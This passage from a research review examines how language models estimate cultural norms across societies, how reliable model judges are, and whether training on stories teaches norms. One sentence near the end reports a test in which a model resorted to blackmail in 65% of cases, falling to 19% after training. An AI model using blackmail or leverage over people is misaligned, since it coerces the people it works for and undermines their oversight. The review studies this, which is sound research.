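When two answers have the same explicit agreement, the shorter one gains 0.046 on the average, which equals Mistral Small's entire lead over the second-placed model.

Kostiuk and colleagues report that Mistral Small wrote shorter and vaguer advice than Mistral Large, which tended to produce long lists. Vague advice may also help, since "talk to her about it" is easier to match than a detailed plan. But they suggest that Mistral Small's frequent use of words such as "should" could mean that it made more suggestions than Mistral Large. Counting each model's suggestions would settle this, as would comparing the models on explicit agreement alone, which does not penalise a long list.

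The averages are also easy to misread. If each suggestion matches at most one other, two identical lists have a stated agreement of only 0.5, so the highest possible average is 0.75. The natural comparison would be how well one guest's advice matches that of the other two. The guests are well-known people speaking on a popular programme, so they may avoid advice that listeners would dislike. The scores measure agreement with what people are willing to recommend in public, which is close to an injunctive norm.

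### Health questions that only hint at the user's norms

Most tests name a country in the prompt. Real users seldom do this, and many people do not follow all the norms of their culture. *CCBENCH* (2026) addresses both points with 60 invented users from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). The researchers randomly assigned each user cultural values, then used these to determine which norms the user followed or rejected. For example, an Afghan user might fast during Ramadan but make medical decisions without consulting the family.

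Each user had 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, which GPT-5.2 wrote. The users never say where they are from, but they may greet the chatbot with "namaste" or mention a relative who decides things for them. The model then answers one of 52 real questions from health forums. GPT-5.2 checked each answer against a list of recommendations for that user, such as fitting medication around the fast. Its own results as a tested model were:

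| What GPT-5.2 saw | Adapted to norms the user follows | Adapted to norms the user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| With the earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| With an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| With the user's norms stated | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The high scores in the right-hand column mostly reflect generic answers rather than success at avoiding stereotypes. In the first row, the model saw only the health question and knew nothing about the user, yet it scored 47.3%, because a generic answer does not bring up fasting or the family. Adding the conversations raised the score by only 4.4 points. The researchers also attribute the high figures to answers that lack cultural content by default.

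Stating the norms in the prompt raised the figure in the left-hand column from 6.5% to 22.2%, so the model had missed many of the hints. But it still failed to adapt to most of the norms it was told, which looks like a failure to use knowledge.

The checklist may explain part of that failure. The Chinese users followed about eight norms each, and the possible norms include avoiding appointments on the 4th and being reluctant to donate organs. A doctor answering a question about a rash would not mention either. Another is stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms have gone, which a good adviser should discourage. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but that share seems implausibly high for any one health question. Doctors from these communities could list the norms a good answer should address, and a score based on their lists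 would be easier to interpret.

### How reliable the scores are

Studies of open answers use three main ways of scoring: a verifier trained on labelled answers, a general model acting as judge, and comparison with answers from people. Researchers have checked most of them against human graders:

| Study | Scorer | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CultureForest* | Trained verifier | 81–86% of labels | – |
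| *CultureForest* | Three leading models as judges | 56–85% of labels | – |
| Arif and colleagues | Gemma and Qwen | 86–87% of labels (κ = 0.72–0.73) | – |
| Vo and Koyejo | GPT-5 | r = 0.72–0.81 | α = 0.65–0.79 |
| *CCBENCH* | GPT-5.2 | 62–64% of labels | 74% of labels |
| Uzor and colleagues, language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | κ = 0.83 | – |
| Uzor and colleagues, cultural accuracy | Gemini 2.0 Flash | κ below 0.12 | – |

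Both κ and α measure agreement corrected for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The statistic r is a correlation.

The trained verifier did best in the only direct comparison, although it is a very small model. Much of its advantage came from one weak model's answers, which it graded correctly 81% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for the judges. On answers from stronger models, the judges were right 74% to 85% of the time, and one judge slightly beat the verifier on Gemini's answers. The verifier was also trained on answers that people had labelled under the same rules, so it had more chance to learn how they distinguished "neutral" from "satisfied". It might lose this advantage in a test with different rules.

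The verifier's accuracy of around 84% is good enough to rank models that differ widely, but not to measure rare events. It found violations in about 0.5% of answers on strict norms. If it had wrongly labelled even a few per cent of these answers neutral when they broke a norm, the true rate would be several times higher, yet its overall accuracy would barely change.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with a human grader's and still be too lenient. When Uzor and colleagues scored how well answers suited the situation, the correlation between the judge and the human grader was 0.88. But the two gave the same score only 22% of the time, because the judge's scores were about 0.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge would have been fairly safe to use for comparing models, but it would have badly misled a researcher deciding whether a model was good enough.

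Judges also need knowledge of the subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash could distinguish good Igbo from bad, but it scored cultural accuracy far too high, and its own explanations were fully correct only about a quarter of the time. Supplying the norm seems to help. In *CRISP* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant norm and scored answers from 1 to 5. Its agreement with people (α = 0.73) was slightly higher than their agreement with one another (0.70). However, a judge used this way measures agreement with the supplied norm, so any mistake in the norm carries over into the scores.

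Some checks are too weak to be informative. The comparison in *CCBENCH* covers 50 answers, so the difference between 64% and 74% could be chance. In *NormGym* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded how accurately models described a norm, and human raters saw its score and reasons before saying whether they agreed. People tend to go along with a score that looks reasonable, so asking the raters for their own scores first would have been a better check.

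Comparing a model's answers with human ones still requires automatic scoring. Kostiuk and colleagues used models to extract and match the suggestions. Annotators found errors in only 4.2% of the matches, but they found some problem in about a quarter of the dilemmas that a model had extracted from the broadcasts, most often a missing detail that could change the advice. Nobody checked whether the final scores agree with people's judgments of which answers are closest to the panel's.

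These studies use their newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge. The results for written advice come from older models, such as GPT-5.2 and o3, so they provide little evidence about how well models released in late 2026 apply the norms they have learned.

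## Comparing models' estimates with a survey of 90 societies

Tests built on the Cultural Atlas take their correct answers from a website, and many others rely on a few annotators per country. A large survey is a more reliable source of correct answers, because many people in each society report how strongly they approve or disapprove of the same act. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used such a survey in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* to check four models' estimates of norms in 90 societies.

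The benchmark is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey that 25,422 people answered in 2023 and 2024. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The survey combines 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus, to make 150 scenarios. Each respondent rated some of the scenarios on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate (−2.5) to extremely appropriate (2.5). The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on about 54 ratings.

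GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated these averages. The English prompt asked the model to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to reply only with the average rating they would give. Each model gave five estimates for every scenario in every society.

### The size of the differences and their pattern

A model can be wrong about cultural differences in two separate ways. Suppose the true averages for a scenario in three societies are −1, 0 and 1:

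| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Spread relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| First model | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Both models estimate the differences between societies at half their actual size. The first model ranks the societies in the correct order, but the second reverses the order.

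Eriksson and colleagues calculated both figures for each scenario and averaged them over all 150. They measured spread by the standard deviation. They also calculated how well each model ranked the 150 scenarios within a single society:

| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 |
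| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 |

The models' estimates reflected which acts people generally accept, but only weakly reflected which societies accept a given act more than others do. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this weakness. Correcting for it and for chance variation in the models' answers raises the correlations across societies only to between .26 and .40.

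The scores in the last column are high partly because societies agree so much. Eriksson and colleagues found in their survey paper that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. A model that gave the same 150 ratings for every country would therefore rank the scenarios fairly well in each one. A high score for a single country is weak evidence that the model's estimates reflect anything particular to that country.

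The narrow spread is not a general reluctance to use extreme numbers. Within a society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey did. It may instead be a reasonable response to weak knowledge, since a forecaster who knows little about a country should stay close to the world average. If $s$ is the model's spread relative to the survey's and $r$ is the correlation, the average squared error in the estimated differences, as a share of the survey's own variance, is

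$$1+s^2-2rs$$

A model that gives every society the same rating has $s=0$ and scores 1. Putting the averages from the table into the formula gives about 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. These rough figures suggest that, when told the country, the models estimated cultural differences little or no better than they would have by ignoring it.

The error is smallest when $s=r$, so with a correlation of .27, the best spread for GPT-5 would be 27% of the survey's, less than its actual 49%. Stretching its estimates to the full spread would raise the squared error by about half. The low correlation is therefore a more serious problem than the narrow spread, and telling a model to exaggerate would not fix it.

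### Kissing, newspapers and change over time

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The correlation across societies between GPT-5's estimates and the survey results averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of the behaviours by correlation was much the same for the other three models.

The survey asked some respondents what a person who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem. The models did better on behaviours that respondents called vulgar, even after an adjustment for how much societies differed over them. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this with GPT-5. Before running the other three models, they publicly registered a prediction that these would show the same pattern, and all three did. The researchers suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity,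 which would give models more text to learn from.

A model might also do well on these behaviours with very little information about each society. The survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues shows that societies that give more weight to protecting individuals, relative to loyalty, authority and purity, are more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. These societies also tend to be much less religious. A rough idea of how religious each country is could therefore be enough to produce fairly good estimates for kissing, but not for newspapers. Researchers could check this by comparing the models' estimates with a ranking of countries by religious belief. The link with vulgarity is itself uncertain, because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

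The models also had trouble estimating change over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies. Since then, people have become more accepting of crying and of listening to music on headphones, and less accepting of flirting and arguing. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. The estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at .46 for Gemini and at .24 or less for the others. Without the headphone scenarios, where the change is easy to guess, Gemini's correlation was .35 and the others' were close to zero.

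### Better than most Americans at estimating American norms

These results look worse than those of an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which covered only the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9. The models estimated the average American rating for each scenario, and the researchers compared each model's average error with how far each person's ratings were from the averages.

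GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than those of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models because they were predicting the average rating, while the participants gave their own. A participant who thinks it is fine to sing on a bus but knows that most people disagree would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what their society accepts, but this argument is only partly convincing.

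A follow-up from the same research group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gives better evidence. In it, 320 people estimated the averages, as the models did, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate because people made different mistakes, whereas averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made the same ones. Combining people's estimates with models' was most accurate.

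Reading in church is an example of a mistake the models shared. Americans rated it 6.4 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even further off.

The models' advantage over individuals did not extend to the rest of the world. In the 90-society study, Eriksson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's averages than 82% of that society's respondents did, averaged over all societies. The other three models beat 46% to 58%. For every model, the share varied widely between societies, from as low as 2% to as high as 99%. Part of the shortfall arose because the models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average.

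### Richer and poorer societies

The models made larger errors for less developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed the effect of how severely each model judged a society overall, leaving only errors about particular scenarios. Across 85 societies, the size of these errors had correlations of between −.52 and −.77 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

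Most of this link disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's survey ratings were and, more importantly, how widely those ratings varied between scenarios. Suppose a model rates every acceptable act 1.5 and every unacceptable one −1.5. It is off by 0.3 in a society where the true averages are 1.2 and −1.2, but by 0.9 where they are 0.6 and −0.6, even though it sorts the acts equally well in both. Less developed societies tended to have ratings that varied less.

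After the adjustment, GPT-5 and Gemini still made slightly smaller errors for more developed societies, while the errors of GPT-5.4 and Claude had no clear link to development. But development and the width of the ratings are closely related (r = .71), so the data cannot fully separate them.

Careless answers could explain some of the narrow range of ratings, because people who click at random give every scenario much the same average. Only about 61% of the survey's respondents passed its attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Repeating the comparison with only those who passed would show whether some of the models' apparent errors are due to noise in the survey.

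The correlation across scenarios, which does not depend on how widely a society spreads its ratings, was also lower in Africa (.76 to .79) than in the West (.86 to .91). This suggests either that the models' estimates are less accurate for African norms or that the African ratings are noisier. But the models were no better at estimating how Western societies differ from the world average. For each point by which a Western society differed from that average, the models' estimates moved 0.18 to 0.29 points in the same direction, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian societies. The models may do well on Western countries mainly because those countries' norms are close to the models' estimates for all societies.

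### Asking in local languages

An English prompt might not bring out what a model learned from Turkish or Persian text, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The average correlation across societies rose by .04 to .12, and the models recovered 22% to 69% of the missing spread, but every model still made the societies too similar.

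The extra spread could come from the language of the question rather than from information about the countries. If a model rates everything a little lower in Turkish than in German, Turks and Germans will appear to differ even if the model has no information about either. To check for this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When they paired each country with its own language, the added differences matched the survey somewhat better for two models, though both improvements were small enough to be chance. The match was no better for the other two models.

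Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so wording cannot explain the difference in their ratings. If a model estimated this difference accurately, each one-point difference between the countries in the survey would correspond to a difference of about one point in its estimates. The corresponding differences were between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models recovered the difference. However, the Saudi survey left out the questions about kissing, so the comparison excludes the behaviour on which models usually did best.

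Other studies have found that the language of the prompt makes little difference. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Zewail and colleagues surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and gave models the same questions in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of people outside the West.

### What the models say when no country is named

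Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared each model's default ratings with its estimates for the 90 societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude Opus 4.6, with the United States second. The models' estimates for the United States were well away from the centre of their estimates for all 90 societies, so they were not treating it as a typical country.

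The survey's actual ratings gave a different result. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their ratings were to a model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default answers therefore resembled the models' estimates of American norms, but several other societies' actual norms were at least as close to those answers as Americans' were.

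The models' general severity may have affected those ranks. If a model's default ratings are too low for most behaviour, they will be closer to those of a strict society than a permissive one, even if they rise and fall across scenarios as the permissive society's do. Adjusting for differences in average rating before ranking the societies would show whether Americans move up.

Similarity between a model's answers and its own portrayal of Americans is weak evidence that the model shares real Americans' norms. The divergence results for film-plot norms also measured this similarity. Studies that compare models' default answers with those of real people better support the claim that models lean towards American views, at least on broad values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking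 and Protestant European countries. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

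On that study's moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. So a set of answers can score as more American without coming from an American point of view, for example if Americans' answers are more alike. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards the Americans by much more than the Chinese average did, so the finding holds. But the study compared only two populations, so it cannot show whether the models would be even closer to Canadians or Swedes.

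The studies are compatible because a model's answers about divorce could match American opinions while its ratings for singing on a bus fit a dozen countries equally well. Describing either result as "the model has American norms" is too broad.

### Students, short scenarios and hidden knowledge

The survey used convenience samples, and in the average society about 70% of respondents were students. If Nigerian students differ from other Nigerians, a model could estimate Nigerian norms accurately and still not match the survey. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general. The average correlation between its estimates and the students' ratings rose only from .28 to .30.

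They also point out that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample (r = .98), but most of the full sample were students, so a close match was likely. The samples' correlations with nationally representative surveys are better evidence. Across countries, these were .73 for views on matters such as abortion and divorce and .85 for belief in God. There is no comparable check for behavior such as singing on a bus, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the survey.

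The results also differ by topic. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's simulated answers reproduced the differences between 27 EU countries with correlations of .63 and .65 on two outcomes, although its averages were biased. The prompts described individual respondents, and characteristics other than country may explain some of the national differences. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), all four models greatly understated how much life satisfaction differs between countries, even though the prompts gave the country of residence.

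The models may lack the knowledge, or the prompts may fail to bring it out. Asking directly how appropriate an act is in a society, or using a scale from 0 to 100, made little difference. GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned briefly before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude did not, but their results differed little. However, each prompt covered only one society, so the models never had to compare how acceptable an act is in Algeria and in Saudi Arabia. Asking for that comparison would test their knowledge better.

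Giving a model a few real ratings from a society could also help to separate the two explanations. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure the researchers supplied. If a few ratings greatly improved a model's estimates for that society's other scenarios, the model would have learned something about how norms go together, even if it could not produce them from the country's name alone.

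The scenarios are also one-line items rather than stories, so respondents had to imagine the details. "Bargain in a job interview" might mean negotiating a salary to one person and haggling to another, so some of the differences the models missed may reflect what people imagined rather than what they would tolerate. A story could also give a model clues that a country's name does not, such as how the other guests at a party react to an argument. The comparison shows that models estimate national differences poorly from a country's name alone, but it doesn't test how well they would use the details in a story.

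## Training experiments on what stories add to survey data

Training experiments can also test whether stories contain information about norms that surveys lack. If they do, a model trained on stories should behave differently from a copy of the same model trained on survey answers, especially when it has to apply a norm to a new situation. But training also changes models in ways that have little to do with norms. For instance, a model may learn to answer in the format a test requires, so a higher score alone does not show what the model learned about norms from the stories.

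### Adding NormAd and Wikipedia to survey answers

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study covered ten cultures, each defined by a language and one or two countries, such as Arabic (Iraq and Jordan) and Portuguese (Brazil). For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights unchanged. Some adapters were trained only on World Values Survey questions and answers, and others on NormAd's etiquette stories, a Wikipedia article about the culture, or a combination.

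The researchers then tested every adapter on all ten cultures. The test texts mostly came from social media, and the model usually had to decide whether a text was offensive or hateful. If adaptation works, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean test. Let $M_{ij}$ be the F1 score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the test for culture $j$. The measure of cultural distinctiveness, C-DIST, is

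$$\text{C-DIST}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

It divides the score of each culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved on that culture's test, then averages the results. With survey training alone, for example, Llama's Arabic adapter scored only 42% as much on the Arabic test as the Spanish adapter, which scored best.

| Training data | C-DIST: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | F1 (out of 100): Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
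|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone tends to make cultures more alike, and that narratives help to keep them distinct. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised C-DIST for all three models, but by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen, and the results have no margin of error. Adding Wikipedia helped only Llama, and adding both sources helped none of the models.

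On the task itself, Llama improved a great deal after training with NormAd, but Gemma and Qwen did better with no training than with any of the combinations. Part of Llama's gain came from following instructions better. It gave unusable answers to 21% of the questions before training and 9% after training on the survey and NormAd.

The researchers also checked whether cultural training damaged factual knowledge, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Survey training lowered Llama's score from 45.4 to 42.8. The version of Llama that had not been trained for chat scored 35.1 before cultural training. Afterward, its score varied widely by culture, from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Training on Turkish opinions seems unlikely to erase so much academic knowledge, so these swings probably reflect a change in how the model answers questions.

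Adding NormAd to the survey data raised the MMLU score to 50.4 for Llama and from 45.3 to 55.2 for Gemma, while Qwen's score fell slightly. Training on NormAd alone cut Llama's score to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1. These low scores are a poor measure of the models' knowledge, because 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were unusable for not following the required form.

### A flaw in the measure of distinctiveness

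A more serious problem with C-DIST is that it can rise because the adapters have become more alike. If all ten adapters behaved identically, each would match the best score on every test and C-DIST would be 1, the highest possible value.

In the published scores for Llama, adapters trained on survey data alone achieved on average 0.76 of the best score on their own culture's test, while the other nine adapters achieved 0.72. With NormAd added, the figures were 0.89 and 0.81. The advantage of own-culture adapters therefore grew from about 0.04 to 0.08, but adapters trained for other cultures shared most of the rise in C-DIST.

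The adapters' rankings changed even less. With survey data alone, a culture's own adapter came first on two of the ten tests. The Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, came first on eight, including the Greek and Bengali tests. With NormAd added, only one culture's own adapter came first, as expected by chance. These results give little reason to think that the adapters had learned ten different sets of norms.

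The test may also be poorly suited to detecting them. NormAd's rules of etiquette have little bearing on whether a post is hateful, and some of the test sets cover only spam detection.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives clearer evidence that survey training can make answers more alike. Ziaei trained Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. The model read a short description of a respondent and predicted that person's answers to questions left out of the training. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of the predicted answers fell from 64% to 50% of the spread among real respondents. For Nigeria, the trained model's spread was only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the five Western countries.

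One question was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The trained model predicted 1 for every respondent in every country, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.4. Ziaei mainly measured variation within countries, but predicting the same answer for everyone also removes the differences between countries.

The training method seems to matter as well as the data. When Ziaei trained a smaller model to imitate survey answers, its spread fell from 73% to 68%. Training the same model to prefer one respondent's answer over another's reduced its spread to 62%. Ziaei tested only survey data, but training on stories in the same way might cause a similar loss.

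### Teaching a model to find the norm in a scene

*NORMCRAFT* (November 2026) trains a model to state the norm behind a scene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned norms from NormAd and a second collection into three kinds of scene: the person has not yet acted, follows the norm, or breaks it. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion parameters and trained on 1,290 scenes based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions.

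The trained model then passes up to three norms to a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which answers the user. A question about sunscreen, for example, might also call for advice about modest clothing. The researchers did not train the answering model, so any improvement had to come from the norms it received.

They tested this on 483 questions from SafeWorld. A model judge checked whether each answer contained the reference norm, and what share of the claims about norms in the answer matched it:

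| Who supplied the norms | Answers containing the reference norm | Claims matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Untrained 9B model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Untrained 9B model, shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Trained 9B model | 76.8% | 53.2% |

The rise from 52.4% to 76.8% is weaker support for training on scenes than it looks, because about 20 of those 24 points came from having an untrained model write down the norms first. This fits the evidence that models often fail to use norms they know. Training added only about four points, and it beat showing the model a few examples by less than three. It did more to reduce irrelevant claims.

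Human graders found even less benefit. Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them, and found the reference norm in 73% of answers guided by the trained model and 75% of those guided by the untrained model with examples. The true difference could plausibly range from 14 points in favour of the untrained model to 10 in favour of the trained one, so the sample is too small to show which was better.

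The researchers also trained models of other sizes. Training lowered the share of answers containing the reference norm by more than two points for the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, and did not change it for the smallest. The share of matching claims rose at every size. Training on scenes therefore seems to have made the models' norms more precise without reliably helping them find the reference norm.

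### Narrative form, cultural facts and amount of text

Neither study separates the effect of stories from that of the facts in them. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' training data, each NormAd entry has background, a rule of thumb, a story and an explanation, so a model could learn the norm from the rule and nothing from the story. The closest thing to a direct comparison of surveys and stories is between models trained on the survey alone and models trained on NormAd alone. Llama had a higher C-DIST when trained on NormAd, while the other two models had a slightly higher C-DIST when trained on the survey.

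NormAd also supplied about four and a half times as much text as Wikipedia across the ten cultures, with nearly 103,000 tokens for Arabic and fewer than 7,000 for Korean. The amount of text cannot fully explain Wikipedia's weaker results, because adding Wikipedia to the survey and NormAd lowered C-DIST for every model. However, the Wikipedia articles often described the wrong place. The Portuguese survey answers came from Brazil, but the article was about the culture of Portugal, and the American answers were paired with an article about England. Wikipedia's weak results are therefore poor evidence that encyclopedic text is less useful than stories.

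The gains with *NORMCRAFT* probably did not come from new facts. The test norms came from a different source, and 610 norms across 124 places is only about five per place. When the researchers gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter model the three most relevant statements from the training data as a plain list, the share of answers containing the reference norm fell to between 66% and 68%, probably because few of those statements applied to the question. The trained model seems to have learned mainly how to state a norm at the right level of detail.

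Two other training experiments suggest that models can improve without learning much about a particular culture. Arif and colleagues trained three models to give advice in scenarios from 67 countries, then tested them on those countries and eight others. The share of advice that fitted the norm rose by 4.5 to 11.8 points for the countries in the training data, and by 3.6 to 8.0 points for the others. Neighbouring countries share some norms, but the models probably also learned a more suitable way of answering. In the CQ-Bench study, Liu and colleagues improved a small model's scores by over 10% with 500 examples based on conversations. The characters' opinions were random, so the examples could not have taught the model which societies hold them.

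Extra cultural text might also help just by reviving what a model learned earlier in training. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled 5.6 million pieces of text and found cultural content in 65% of a multilingual sample used for initial training. The figure was 12% for a collection used to teach models to follow instructions, and under 1% for one used to teach reasoning. The drop is partly due to their method, because they labelled whole documents from the first stage but only the prompts from the later ones. Still, a model recently trained on mathematics may respond to almost any cultural text.

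Models are also trained on many stories before anyone trains them on norms, so a few hundred NormAd stories are a tiny addition to their training data. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measured narrative features in about 13 million passages from a large public training collection and found that these features were spread unevenly across sources and topics.

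### The missing control

To isolate the effect of stories, researchers would need to teach the same norms to copies of one model in different forms. Take the norm that Indonesians do not open presents as soon as they receive them. The copies could read:

- a plain statement of the norm;
- the statement reworded many times, to match the length of the stories;
- a list of cases that gives the same roles and settings as the stories;
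- stories in which hosts put presents aside and nobody states the rule;
- stories of the same length, set in Indonesia, that do not involve the norm.

The list of cases is important because a story about presents also includes who gives them and who is watching. If the copy trained on stories did better than the one trained on plain statements, these details could be the cause rather than the narrative. If it also did better than the copy trained on the list of cases, the narrative form would be the likelier explanation. An improvement in the last copy would suggest that any text about Indonesia helps.

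Every copy would need the same tests, some written as questionnaires and some as stories, because a model has an advantage on the form it trained on. The tests should include new situations involving norms from the training data, and norms from countries the training data left out. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since differences as small as 0.02 could come from chance.

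Nobody appears to have run this experiment with cultural norms. The closest comparison is in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Anthropic's Claude models their constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. They wrote several sets of documents about the constitution, turned each set into questions and answers with nearly the same content, and trained separate models on the two forms. The models trained on documents remembered the facts better and made up fewer of them, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. So the form of a text can matter even when the content hardly changes, but these documents were not necessarily stories.

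Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these stories together with documents about the constitution reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. Because the training combined the two kinds of text, this result does not show how much the stories contributed.

*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) didn't use stories, but it turned World Values Survey answers into general statements, such as one about Americans' belief in God and an afterlife. Using these statements either in prompts or in training brought models' answers closer to those of the culture. An experiment could compare stories with a list of these statements.

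Much of the other material already exists. *NORMCRAFT* includes direct questions about norms as well as scenes, but trains its model only on the scenes. Training a second copy on questions about the same 610 norms would be an inexpensive first step. For a larger test of narrative form, *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2025) provides three million short fables with explicit lessons, which small models can generate for about 14 cents per thousand. One copy of a model could learn from the fables and another from the lessons alone. The fables are all in English, so they would suit a study of narrative form better than one of cultural differences.
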